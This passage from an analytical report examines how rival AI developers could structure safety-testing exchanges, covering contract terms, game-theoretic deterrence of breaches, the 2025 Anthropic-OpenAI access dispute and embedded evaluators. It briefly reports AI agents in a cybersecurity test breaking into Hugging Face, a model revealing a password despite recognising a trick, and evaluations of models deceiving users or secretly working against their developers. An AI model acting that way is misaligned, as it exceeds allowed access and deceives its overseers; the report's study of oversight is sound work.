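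Rules requiring every member to report certain incidents could reduce one kind of free-riding, in which a company reads everyone else's reports but stays silent about its own incidents. But the rules could also make members less candid in the Forum. The Forum warned in its May brief that companies will limit what they share voluntarily if taking part exposes them to formal reporting duties. A developer might hesitate to mention a near miss to its competitors if it then had to file a report and face an auditor's questions. The Forum's answer is to keep formal reports for incidents above a clear threshold and leave near misses to voluntary exchange. This seems sensible, though six competing companies have an interest in setting the threshold high.

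### Who would stay outside

Meta and developers of open models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, would at first avoid SAFA's assessments and probably its costs. They could be seen as free riders, because they would still benefit if the standards prevented an accident that would have damaged trust in the whole industry.

Many outsiders think the cooperation favours the leading companies. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. 李 reports a similar worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers in particular could struggle to take part in setting the standards.

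The threshold matters most here. A company outside the first round has no immediate burden, but it may reach the threshold two years later and face rules that three larger competitors wrote around their own products. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers could follow a rule requiring developers to monitor how customers use the model, but a developer whose users download the model could not. Fixed costs would also burden small companies, as SEMATECH's minimum dues did, because a thorough test of a dangerous capability costs about as much for a developer with few customers as for one with millions.

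Exempting small developers, as Hassabis suggested, would address the cost to them but wouldn't give them a say in the rules. Seats on the working group would help with that. By late September the companies had not decided how membership would work, so the design that critics object to could still change. Someone who had worked with the Forum had a different criticism, that companies and politicians sometimes create a new body mainly to respond to public worry.

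### Has it started?

As of early December 2026, SAFA is best described as planned. A news aggregator reported that it formally launched in October 2026, but that conflicts with the companies' reported timetable of the end of 2026 or early 2027, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a launch. The terms that would decide whether SAFA is balanced, including fees, votes and penalties, do not appear to be public.

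The White House accord of September has moved faster than SAFA and includes two companies whose heads opposed a new regulator. On 3 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, met officials to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. If SAFA opens in 2027, its founders will already have chosen the auditors it is supposed to certify.

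## Which contract terms keep an exchange balanced?

The terms of SAFA and of the 2025 tests are not public, but governments and research consortia have published many cooperation agreements, which show how lawyers word promises about access, information and withdrawal. The most useful are US science agreements with Japan and China, US rules on joint work with government laboratories, and a model contract for EU-funded research. Their drafters did not have AI developers in mind. Governments don't compete for customers, so a clause that satisfied two governments might not satisfy two companies.

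### A schedule of models, depth and dates

A developer that promises "full access" to its model may mean the ordinary customer interface, while its partner expects to see checkpoints. A schedule in the contract prevents this misunderstanding by listing, for each side, the models, what testers can see, when access starts and ends, how many tests they can run, and how fast the owner will answer questions. If the schedule specified access to reasoning text, both sides would notice a gap like the one in 2025 before testing began.

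DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), the model contract for EU-funded projects, uses a list in a similar way. Partners list the existing knowledge and property they will make available, and they have no duty to give access to anything else. A partner can add an item by giving written notice, but needs the approval of the project's general assembly to change or withdraw one. Developers could copy this rule, so that either could add a model at any time but would need the other's approval to remove one.

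A contract schedule that names the models to be tested goes out of date quickly. In 2025, such a schedule would have missed GPT-5. It is safer to specify "the most capable model on sale on the first day of testing", although a company could then delay a launch by a week to keep its new model out.

### What comparable access meant for the United States and Japan

The United States and Japan signed the *Japan Science And Technology Agreement* (1988) after what The Scientist's *Reagan Aides Question His Pact With Japan* called a bitter feud over access to research facilities. According to *Technology Must Travel 2-Way Street*, a February 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, American negotiators wanted Japan to acknowledge an imbalance.

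The agreement promised visiting researchers "comparable access to major government-sponsored or government-supported programs and facilities". It also promised comparable access to information. Each country's contributions were to be "commensurate with the two nations' respective scientific and technological strengths and resources".

To see whether the promise was being kept, the governments could set up a task force to monitor researchers' access and collect annual figures on how many worked in each other's research systems. They also promised language training, fellowships, and "comparable efforts" to encourage scientists to apply. This support mattered because a place in a Japanese laboratory is of limited use to an American who cannot follow the discussion there. For AI developers, the equivalent would be documentation and an engineer who helps the partner's testers get their tools working.

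There is little evidence on whether the agreement worked. At the outset, Deborah Wince of the White House science office warned that Japan had failed to follow through on earlier promises. In 1999 the governments loosened supervision by replacing the annual review meeting with "a regular" one and no longer requiring the review report every year. But they kept renewing the agreement, including through a 2014 protocol that the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific cooperation* (2014) reproduces. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists the agreement as expired. Repeated renewal suggests that both governments thought the agreement worth having, but it doesn't show that access became comparable. Even good figures on visiting researchers would not have shown what the visitors were allowed to see.

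### Parity clauses

When two companies sign, they agree on a schedule of what each will give. Under a parity clause, a company that later receives better access than it gives must match that access. For example, if company A opens a checkpoint to company B's testers in the third week, B might have two weeks to open one of its own.

American law has a looser reciprocity test for foreign partners that want to work with government laboratories. President Reagan's Executive Order 12591, published by the Reagan Library (1987), directs agencies to consider whether the partner's government or company will "permit and encourage" Americans to make similar agreements "on a comparable basis". The statute on these agreements, section 3710a in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a laboratory director to consider only whether the foreign government "permits" such agreements.

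Neither text requires a laboratory to refuse a partner whose country is closed, so an official can consider the question and sign anyway. The statute also bases the decision on a government's conduct, so a company that shares generously could lose a contract because its home country does not. Two developers can avoid both weaknesses by writing into their contract an automatic duty that depends on what each of them does.

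If a parity clause automatically requires B to open a checkpoint in return for examining A's, B can avoid the duty by declining to look, and A then loses a useful examination of its model. The clause should therefore let B offer an agreed substitute, such as extra staff time. It should also exempt urgent warnings.

### Staged exchange

Suppose developers A and B each have 12 test methods to share. If A sends all 12 first, it risks getting none in return. If they exchange three at a time, and A sends the next three only after B has sent three back, A is never owed more than three. Smaller stages reduce the risk further but take more administration.

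Each stage can also go deeper than the last. Two developers might start with public models, continue with reasoning text, and move on to unreleased models only if the earlier rounds went well.

Staging works badly when most of the value is in a single idea, because A cannot disclose the idea in parts. It also does little to ensure quality, since B can deliver three weak methods on time and A may need weeks to discover that they are weak. In the last stage, B risks no further loss by holding back, so the parties should not leave the most valuable item until the end.

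In 1999, the United States and Japan began requiring partners in a joint research project to agree on the rights to any inventions before work began. If they had not agreed within nine months, either partner could refer the matter to a joint committee, and without an accepted solution the research "will not be initiated". This protects partners from having to negotiate after they have committed staff, when it is harder to walk away, but it also means some worthwhile projects never start. Developers could use the same approach for long projects, but a nine-month negotiation would be too long for a three-week test.

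### Named staff and secondments

One company may assign two senior engineers to an exercise while the other provides only a contact email address. A staff clause can prevent this by setting out roles, weekly hours and response times. Naming individuals is riskier, because people change jobs and competing developers recruit from one another. The clause can instead require each company to replace anyone who leaves with someone of similar experience.

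Secondments raise the harder question of who owns what a visitor invents. Under the US-Japan agreement of 1988, a host that was expected to make "a major and substantial contribution" to the programme could claim a visitor's invention in every country. Otherwise, the host could claim it everywhere except the visitor's own country, where the rights went to the visitor or the organisation that sent them.

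In 1999 the governments replaced this rule with one that favoured the inventor. Unless they agreed otherwise with the host, visitors now received rights and royalties under the host's standard arrangement, which the host had to disclose if the visitor's employer asked. Between AI developers, a rule like this could produce an unequal result even if the same wording applied to both. If developer A's standard contract gives A everything its visitors invent, while developer B's lets visitors keep their inventions, A gains from secondments in both directions.

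A host can also comply with the contract but teach its visitor very little, for instance by assigning them to a team that does no sensitive work. The clause should name the visitor's team and the systems they can use. Hosts have some reason for caution, given what cloud companies learned by exchanging staff with AI developers.

### Paying for computing power

Splitting computing time equally places a heavier burden on the company with less computing power. Suppose a joint evaluation needs 1,000 hours on a large cluster, and company A can spare 9,000 hours while company B can spare 1,000. If each provides 500 hours, B gives up half its spare capacity and A gives up less than 6%. If each provides a tenth of what it can spare, A gives 900 hours and B gives 100.

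A might then expect more say over which tests to run, since it pays nine-tenths of the cost. The contract can instead give both sides an equal vote, whatever they pay. However, the US-Japan agreement calls for costs to reflect each side's "risks, benefits and management shares". On that principle, B should pay more than a tenth if it expects to learn more from the results.

Under the statute on government laboratories, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, "but not funds", while its partner can also contribute money. Allowing non-cash contributions suits a developer with idle computers, because providing machine time costs it much less than the market price. Reagan's order also limited what a laboratory could pay when it joined an industrial consortium under one programme, generally to 25% of the consortium's budget. A limit like this makes the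 other members less dependent on one contributor, but it would also stop a rich developer from paying for tests that a poorer one cannot afford.

When one developer tests another's model through an API, the model's owner pays for the computing. If A's testers hold ten times as many conversations with B's model as B's testers hold with A's, B bears most of the expense. The contract could give each side the same free allowance and require it to pay the owner's costs for anything beyond that.

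### Who owns what before and after

A company that brings good testing tools to a joint project risks its partner continuing to use them after the project ends. Lawyers deal with this by separating *background* (what each party knew or owned beforehand) from *results* (what the project produces).

Under DESCA, which works within EU rules on access to research results, the party that generates a result owns it. Other partners can use that result or the owner's background if they can show they need it, and the test of need is stricter for use in their own business than for work on the project.

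| Use | When a partner "needs" access | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the project | Without it, the work would be impossible, significantly delayed or significantly more costly in money or staff | Free, unless the partners agreed otherwise for listed background |
| Exploiting its own results | Without it, this would be "technically or legally impossible" | Fair and reasonable terms for background, and either such terms or free use for results |

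A partner has twelve months after the project ends to ask for access. Under these rules, B could use A's testing tools for free during a joint evaluation but could seldom keep them afterwards.

A rule that each developer owns the findings it generates causes a problem in model testing. If developer A finds a fault in developer B's model, A would own the finding, and B might have to ask a competitor for permission to repair its own product. B therefore needs an explicit, permanent right to use findings about its model without payment.

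Partners can also leave their best material off the list. DESCA's commentary tells them to check what others are listing "and (more importantly) not listing!" If something essential turns out to be missing, the consortium has to find a solution case by case. A right to use software does not include the source code unless the parties agree otherwise.

*DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), from BayFOR, a Bavarian organisation that advises on research funding, calls DESCA the de facto standard for such projects. It reports a new version in March 2026, with no changes to access rights among the main amendments. Wide use suggests that partners find the wording workable. It is weaker evidence that the gains are balanced, partly because these projects also depend on a public funder that can withhold money, and two developers would not have such a funder.

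### Licences back to the discloser

If A gives B a method and B improves it, A can end up with the worse version of its own method. A *grant-back licence* prevents this by giving A the right to use B's improvements.

The government gets a similar right when its laboratories work with companies. A company can get an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to an invention by laboratory staff, and in return the government receives a "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up license" to use it. The company keeps inventions made only by its own employees, but normally gives the government a licence to use those too.

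In exceptional circumstances, the statute also lets the government require an exclusive licensee to license another applicant if the licensee does not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need. Developers could adapt this exception in their own contracts by requiring a company that owns the only good repair for a dangerous fault to license it to others on reasonable terms.

A licence back can discourage the recipient from investing in improvements, because the discloser will get them as well. Congress accepted this argument for inventions from nuclear weapons laboratories. For five years from October 2000, officials could give up the government's licence to such inventions if keeping it would "substantially inhibit" the commercial use of something important to national security.

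National law can also override an agreement's terms. *The Revised US China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), from China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, explains that the US-China science agreement called for equitable sharing of rights, while a Chinese regulation gave improvements to the party that made them. It argues that the regulation took priority because the State Council had issued it, whereas only a ministry had negotiated the agreement.

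The two governments partly avoided the conflict in 2018 by telling researchers to negotiate ownership themselves. China revised the regulation in 2019 after an American complaint at the World Trade Organization. But the 2024 version of the agreement does not provide for exchanging patent information, and China IPR describes the lack of such an exchange as a past problem. Without that information, a partner may not know about an improvement it could claim a share of.

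AI developers could face a similar conflict with their investors. Microsoft, for example, has rights to much of OpenAI's technology and might have a claim to something OpenAI develops with a competitor. Before the partners share anything valuable, each developer should therefore have to disclose who else holds rights to its results.

### Promises to share data

The latest US-China science and technology agreement, signed in December 2024, contains what the State Department called "newly established and strengthened provisions on transparency and data reciprocity" (McKenzie 2024). Its wording can serve as a model for contracts between AI developers, but they can't cooperate under the agreement itself, because it covers only basic research and excludes work on AI, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.

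*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an annex that gives government agencies an optional way to exchange data. Elsewhere, each country promises its "best efforts" to provide access to "relevant geographic areas, institutions, data and materials".

A promise of best efforts is flexible, which probably made it easier to sign, but it is hard to enforce because a party can blame its own laws. China's 2021 Data Security Law, for example, makes working with data there more difficult. Results under the older promises were mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) found China's performance uneven and noted reports that it had withheld flu strains, but CSIS credits cooperation on flu surveillance with helping to improve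 the seasonal vaccine. The new promises were hard to test at first, since CSIS found that cooperation between the two governments was still highly constrained in 2025.

Two developers can usually promise more than best efforts. Their contract could list the data each will provide, with a delivery date. If a company believes the law prevents delivery, the contract could require it to name the law and offer the closest lawful alternative.

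### Limits on use

When B tests A's model, B collects thousands of outputs that it could use to train its own model. A *purpose limit* protects A's competitive position by forbidding that use. Under DESCA, partners may use results and background "only for the purposes for which Access Rights to it have been granted", and the owner can ask for further conditions before giving access.

In a joint evaluation, the model's owner would usually forbid the tester to train on the model's outputs or to use what the tester learns in a product. A complete ban would go too far because it would also block useful safety work. Suppose B's testers collect 300 conversations in which A's model deceives a user. B might want to use them to train a monitor that detects deception in any model, including B's own. The Frontier Model Forum makes a comparable exception by letting members use a reported jailbreak to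 create training examples for a fix. The contract could permit training for monitors and fixes, and require B to record which data it used.

Such limits are difficult to enforce because training leaves few obvious traces. If B has a better model six months later, A's outputs may or may not have contributed to it. A can reduce the temptation to misuse its outputs by restricting bulk downloads, which is more reliable than proving misuse afterwards.

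### What staff remember

Staff still know what they learned from confidential files after the files are deleted. A *residuals clause* lets them keep using general ideas they remember, as long as they don't consult or deliberately memorise confidential documents. Without one, a tester who later suggests an improvement to her own company's model might be accused of taking it from a competitor.

The same clause favors the side with better learners. It can also undo much of the purpose limit, since an experienced engineer may need to remember only one sentence about how a competitor trains its models.

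DESCA's confidentiality section has no residuals clause. A recipient is free to use information that it already knew or developed "completely independently", but it must be able to show this. These terms protect the discloser well, but in safety work they could force a company to choose testers who have no role in building its models, and those testers may be the least able to use the findings.

As a compromise, a contract could let testers freely use the techniques they remember for attacking and repairing models, because both sides want those to spread, but not what they remember about training methods or unreleased products. For the most sensitive access, a company could also keep its testers off related product work for a few months, although it would lose some of its best people's time.

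### Review before publication

A company might agree to tests and then block publication when the results are bad. If only one of the two companies does this, the public sees only the other's faults. Review periods solve part of this problem by letting the tested company correct mistakes without giving it a veto.

DESCA requires 45 days' notice of a publication. Partners have 30 days to object. An objection must fit a permitted ground, such as harm to the partner's legitimate interests or the inclusion of its confidential information, and must request specific changes. The partner can delay publication for at most 90 days after objecting. For inventions, the US-Japan agreement normally limited such delays to six months.

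Even after DESCA's 90-day limit, the authors can publish only if they have addressed the objections, and the duty of confidentiality still applies. A developer that marks a lot of material as confidential could therefore come close to having a veto. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand to keep working attack prompts and model internals confidential, but not scores or descriptions of faults.

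The waiting time before publication also needs to be shorter for AI. After 120 days, people may no longer be using the tested model. Two weeks should be enough to correct errors, and the delay should be longer only if publication would help attackers before the owner has fixed the problem. If the companies still disagree, each can publish its own interpretation of the same result.

### Suspension and withdrawal

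If B stops answering questions halfway through, A can be left providing full access while getting very little in return. A suspension clause lets A pause too, without ending the agreement.

DESCA's breach procedure is slow. When the general assembly identifies a breach, the responsible partner gets formal notice and 30 days to fix it. The assembly can remove the partner if the breach is substantial and continues. In a project with ten members, the other nine can judge whether one is in breach, but two developers have no one else to judge and would only accuse each other. They need a trigger that requires less judgement, such as a missed date in the schedule.

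The US-Japan changes of 1999 included an automatic pause for disputes over intellectual property that one of the countries did not protect. Work stopped during consultations unless the partners agreed to continue, and either partner could end the project after three months without a settlement. With an automatic pause, the injured party doesn't have to prove fault. However, a company that wanted to leave could start a dispute in order to do so. Companies should keep warning each other about serious faults during any pause.

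Withdrawal rules can also discourage a company from learning what it wants and then leaving. Under DESCA, a partner removed for a breach loses its access rights immediately, while one that leaves with the others' consent keeps its rights to the results up to that date. Any partner that leaves must keep giving the others the access it promised. This duty is probably a stronger deterrent than losing access for a developer that has already learned what it wanted.

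### Deletion and duties that survive

After the exercise, each side still has the other's outputs, transcripts and perhaps confidential documents. DESCA lets the owner require the recipient to return or destroy confidential information. The recipient must delete electronic copies "to the extent practically possible" but may keep a copy if the law requires it or as proof of its continuing obligations.

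The exception for practicality could be large in AI. B can delete a folder of transcripts, but if it has trained a model on them, removing their influence may require retraining the model. This is a good reason to forbid such training from the start rather than rely on deletion later. Deletion can also destroy useful evidence, so the tested company should first receive the transcripts it needs to reproduce and fix the faults.

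Some duties have to outlast the exchange, or a company could leave and use its partner's secrets the next day. DESCA's confidentiality duties last five years after the funder's final payment. The American statute allows laboratories to protect confidential results for up to five years. Since 2021, it has allowed up to 30 years in total for technology, including nuclear technology, that needs that long to reach the market.

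Thirty years of confidentiality would be far too long for most AI test results, but a single period is unlikely to suit everything. A model's performance on a particular test may be public within months, while its training method could remain valuable for longer. A duty to warn should also outlast the agreement, so that a company that finds a dangerous fault while rereading its records a year later has to tell the model's owner.

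### A term sheet for a second joint evaluation

In the following example term sheet, companies A and B and all the numbers are invented. A shows testers its model's full reasoning text, but B hides its own because it fears competitors would use the text to copy its model.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Models | Each side's most capable model on sale on the first day. Either side can add a model, and neither can withdraw one |
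| Timing | Week 1 for setting up tools, weeks 2 to 4 for testing, exchange of results in week 6 |
| Access | Customer API, with external filters off for the listed tests |
| Reasoning text | A shows all of it. B chooses option 1 or option 2 before week 1 |
| Staff | One researcher and one engineer from each side, ten hours a week each, with replies within one working day |
| Cost | 20,000 free conversations each way, then the tester pays the owner's costs |
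| Findings | Each company can use findings about its own model free and permanently. Testers keep their methods |
| Use | Testing, monitors and repairs only. No other training on outputs, and no product use |
| Memory | Staff can reuse attack and repair techniques, but nothing about how the other model was built |
| Publication | Two weeks' review, up to 30 days' delay for a repair, no veto |
| Suspension | Either side can pause if the other is five working days late. Safety warnings continue |
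| Ending | Deletion within 30 days, confidentiality for two years, duty to warn for two years |

Without the line on reasoning text, the sheet would be almost symmetrical, but A would still learn less. B has two ways to restore the balance.

Under **option 1, equal disclosure**, B lets A's two staff members read its reasoning text on a screen but not download it, and A gives B's staff the same access. If each person reads 50 conversations a day for the 15 working days of testing, each side sees the reasoning in 1,500 conversations. That is enough to look for patterns of deception but probably far too little to copy a model, even if the readers could keep the text.

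**Option 2** is an agreed substitute for sharing B's text. B keeps the text private, but A can select 300 conversations for B's staff to examine. The staff answer questions agreed in advance about each one, such as whether the model suspected a test or planned to mislead the user. This takes them 50 hours at ten minutes per conversation, and a neutral evaluator inspects a sample of the answers. Because B still sees all of A's text, B also gives A another 10,000 free conversations.

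Option 1 is better for finding unexpected faults. A list of prepared questions might have missed the 2025 case in which Claude recognised a trick but still revealed the password. Option 2 also relies on B's staff to interpret their own model fairly, but it is much better than an answer with no information about the reasoning, and it may be all that B will accept.

The extra conversations are a rough form of compensation, since there is no standard way to compare the value of test runs and reasoning text. A has to decide whether the conversations are enough before testing starts, because it can no longer use its reasoning text to bargain once B's testers have read it for three weeks. If B rejects both options, A can hide its own text, which would make access more comparable but leave both sides knowing less.

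## How can each side check the other's performance and respond to a breach?

A developer knows what it has received from its partner but usually has to guess what the partner withheld. Under the term sheet in the previous section, for example, company A can count the conversations that B allows it and time B's replies. If B's staff leave the three worst conversations out of a file, however, A just gets a slightly shorter file.

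Outside investigators ran into this problem at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the incident. According to The Indian Express, they spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been innocent, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got. But they had to spot the gaps in more material than they could read, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability"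 than human researchers.

A breach is easier to catch when B has promised access to its public model, because A can put the same 200 harmless questions to the test account and to an ordinary customer account. A large difference in the answers suggests that B has supplied a different model. This doesn't work for an unreleased model, because A has nothing to compare it with.

### How the next round deters a breach

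If A can detect a breach, even late, the prospect of further rounds gives B a reason to comply. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how strong that reason has to be. Suppose each company gets 3 per round when both are open and 1 when both hold back. If only one holds back, it gets 5 and the open one gets 0. Suppose also that A stays open until B first holds back, then holds back in every later round, a strategy game theorists call *grim trigger*.

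Let δ (delta) be the weight that B puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because B prefers gains now and because the exchange might end. If B stays open, it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If B holds back, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Staying open is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6 to B. At 0.8, staying open is worth 15 and holding back only 9.

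This result assumes that A notices at once. If A needs three rounds to notice, B collects 5 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so B must weight the next round at about 0.79 or more. Better checking can therefore partly make up for a shorter relationship.

The weight, δ, also depends on how likely another round is. If a company puts that chance at 40%, its δ can't be above 0.4, so even the threat of permanent retaliation would not deter it from a breach. More than a year after the 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic had not reported a second round. If they had expected no second round, neither would have had much reason to fear retaliation for a breach in the first.

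### When the accusation is mistaken

Suppose an engineer at B falls ill, B's answers arrive a week late, and A concludes that B is being evasive. Under grim trigger, that one mistake ends cooperation for good. If each round carries a 5% chance of such a mistake, cooperation is more likely than not to end by the fourteenth round, even if neither side cheats.

*Tit-for-tat* is a milder strategy. A company starts by being open and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. If B breaches, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, so the threat works only if B values that round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. Mistakes still lower both companies' payoffs. If A wrongly thinks B held back, A holds back in the next round, B does the same in the round after that, and they keep taking turns, each averaging 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both holding back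 at the same time. Over a long enough run, two tit-for-tat players who occasionally misread each other average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are, the same as if each chose by tossing a coin every round.

*Generous tit-for-tat*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, forgives some breaches. To see how many A can afford to forgive, suppose B is considering a single breach. It would gain 5 − 3 = 2 now and lose 3 in the next round if A retaliates. If A forgives a share *q* of breaches, B's expected loss is 3(1 − q). The breach doesn't pay as long as

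3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q ≤ 1/3.

A can therefore forgive up to one breach in three. If it forgives that often, a quarrel that began with one mistaken retaliation ends after an average of two more retaliations. The one-in-three limit applies when the next round counts as much as the present one. If the next round counts only 0.8 times as much, A can forgive at most one breach in six.

A company can respond generously to a missed deadline by asking for an explanation first, and then using a suspension clause only for the part of the exchange that the breach affects. This is more practical than forgiving breaches at random, which companies are unlikely to do. Companies also can't publish a fixed allowance, because a partner that knows it can miss every third deadline without penalty will probably do so.

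A can be too forgiving even when it believes the excuse. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled sellers who have agreed to keep prices high but can see only the market price. When the price falls, they cannot tell whether a rival has secretly sold more or demand was weak. In the model, they respond to a low price by competing hard for a limited time, even though nobody has cheated, because somebody would cheat if there were no such response. By the same reasoning, a short automatic pause after a missed date can be worth keeping even if most dates are missed for honest reasons.

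### The access dispute of August 2025

Between their 2025 tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute over an alleged breach of Anthropic's terms. *Wired* reported in August that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's API access to Claude. The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. According to Engadget's summary, the allegation was that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models. An Anthropic spokesman called this a direct violation of the terms.

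According to *Wired*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude's answers with its own models' on coding and writing as well as safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard practice in the industry. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, since its own API was still open to Anthropic.

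Anthropic also said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, so in effect it had ended only OpenAI's commercial access. The two companies published the findings of their joint tests later that month. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI told TechCrunch that the dispute and the tests were unrelated.

Keeping the channels separate means that a quarrel over coding tools doesn't stop work that protects the people who use the models, and that a wrong accusation does less damage. No court or neutral party appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke the terms, so Anthropic was both the accuser and the judge. OpenAI did not retaliate by closing its API. A generous player would do the same, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep a customer.

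Safety testing is hard to distinguish from competitive research. OpenAI described its work as evaluation, but Anthropic called it a breach. A company can use the same 500 coding questions to check a rival's model for dangerous abilities and to find out where its own product is behind. Developers could reduce the ambiguity by running safety tests through a separate account that allows only tests listed in advance and keeps a log both sides can read. Even then, the company that owns the model can close the account. Anthropic gave its assurance of access in a press statement, and any contract behind it is not public.

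### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with an employee's access can see much that a partner with only API access can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

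Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank supervisor works for the regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic first named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic was to pay for the evaluation. This made Faculty an awkward choice. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

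METR followed in October, when six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the work of the four evaluators named in the first section. Transluce, one of the four, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger thezvi collected the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

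| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including under attack | Early stage, more limited access than METR |
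| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
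| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

At Anthropic, METR has the strongest publication rights of the seven. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. These terms were new, as both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the article in The Indian Express.

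Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks by its staff. It also means a worried employee's account may reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

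The blogger thezvi welcomed the four appointments but argued they fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, a task that was central to Amodei's proposal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

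Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the gap. OpenAI concedes part of it in a footnote to its announcement, which describes METR's task as less expansive than the one METR had proposed. But the company calls this a first phase and plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with deeper access. ITPro reported that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord, which does not require employee-level access.

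### Why two matching promises are not an exchange

Neither company gained a way to observe the other when Altman matched Amodei's promise, although the step looked reciprocal. METR's staff at Anthropic can't brief OpenAI on what they see there, so OpenAI has to rely on what METR publishes.

The threat that supports cooperation in a repeated game is therefore missing. If OpenAI gives its evaluators less access than Anthropic gives METR, Anthropic loses nothing that OpenAI owed it. Anthropic could cut METR's access in response, but it would break a public promise and lose METR's findings, while OpenAI would hardly suffer. The main penalty for breaking a promise is embarrassment in front of staff, customers and politicians. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators, which would add government penalties.

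Evaluators could still support an exchange by confirming that each company keeps some other agreement. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to repair a certain class of fault before releasing a model. Each could rely on the evaluators at the other company to check its repairs, as long as those evaluators could see the repairs and were free to report a failure.

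A November report by METR shows how much a competitor might still miss. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. "We redacted a lot", Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

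This work was separate from the embedded programme, but the conflict would be the same there. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how fast Anthropic was moving and why, but McCandlish had a good reason to hide the explanation from a rival.

### One auditor for several developers

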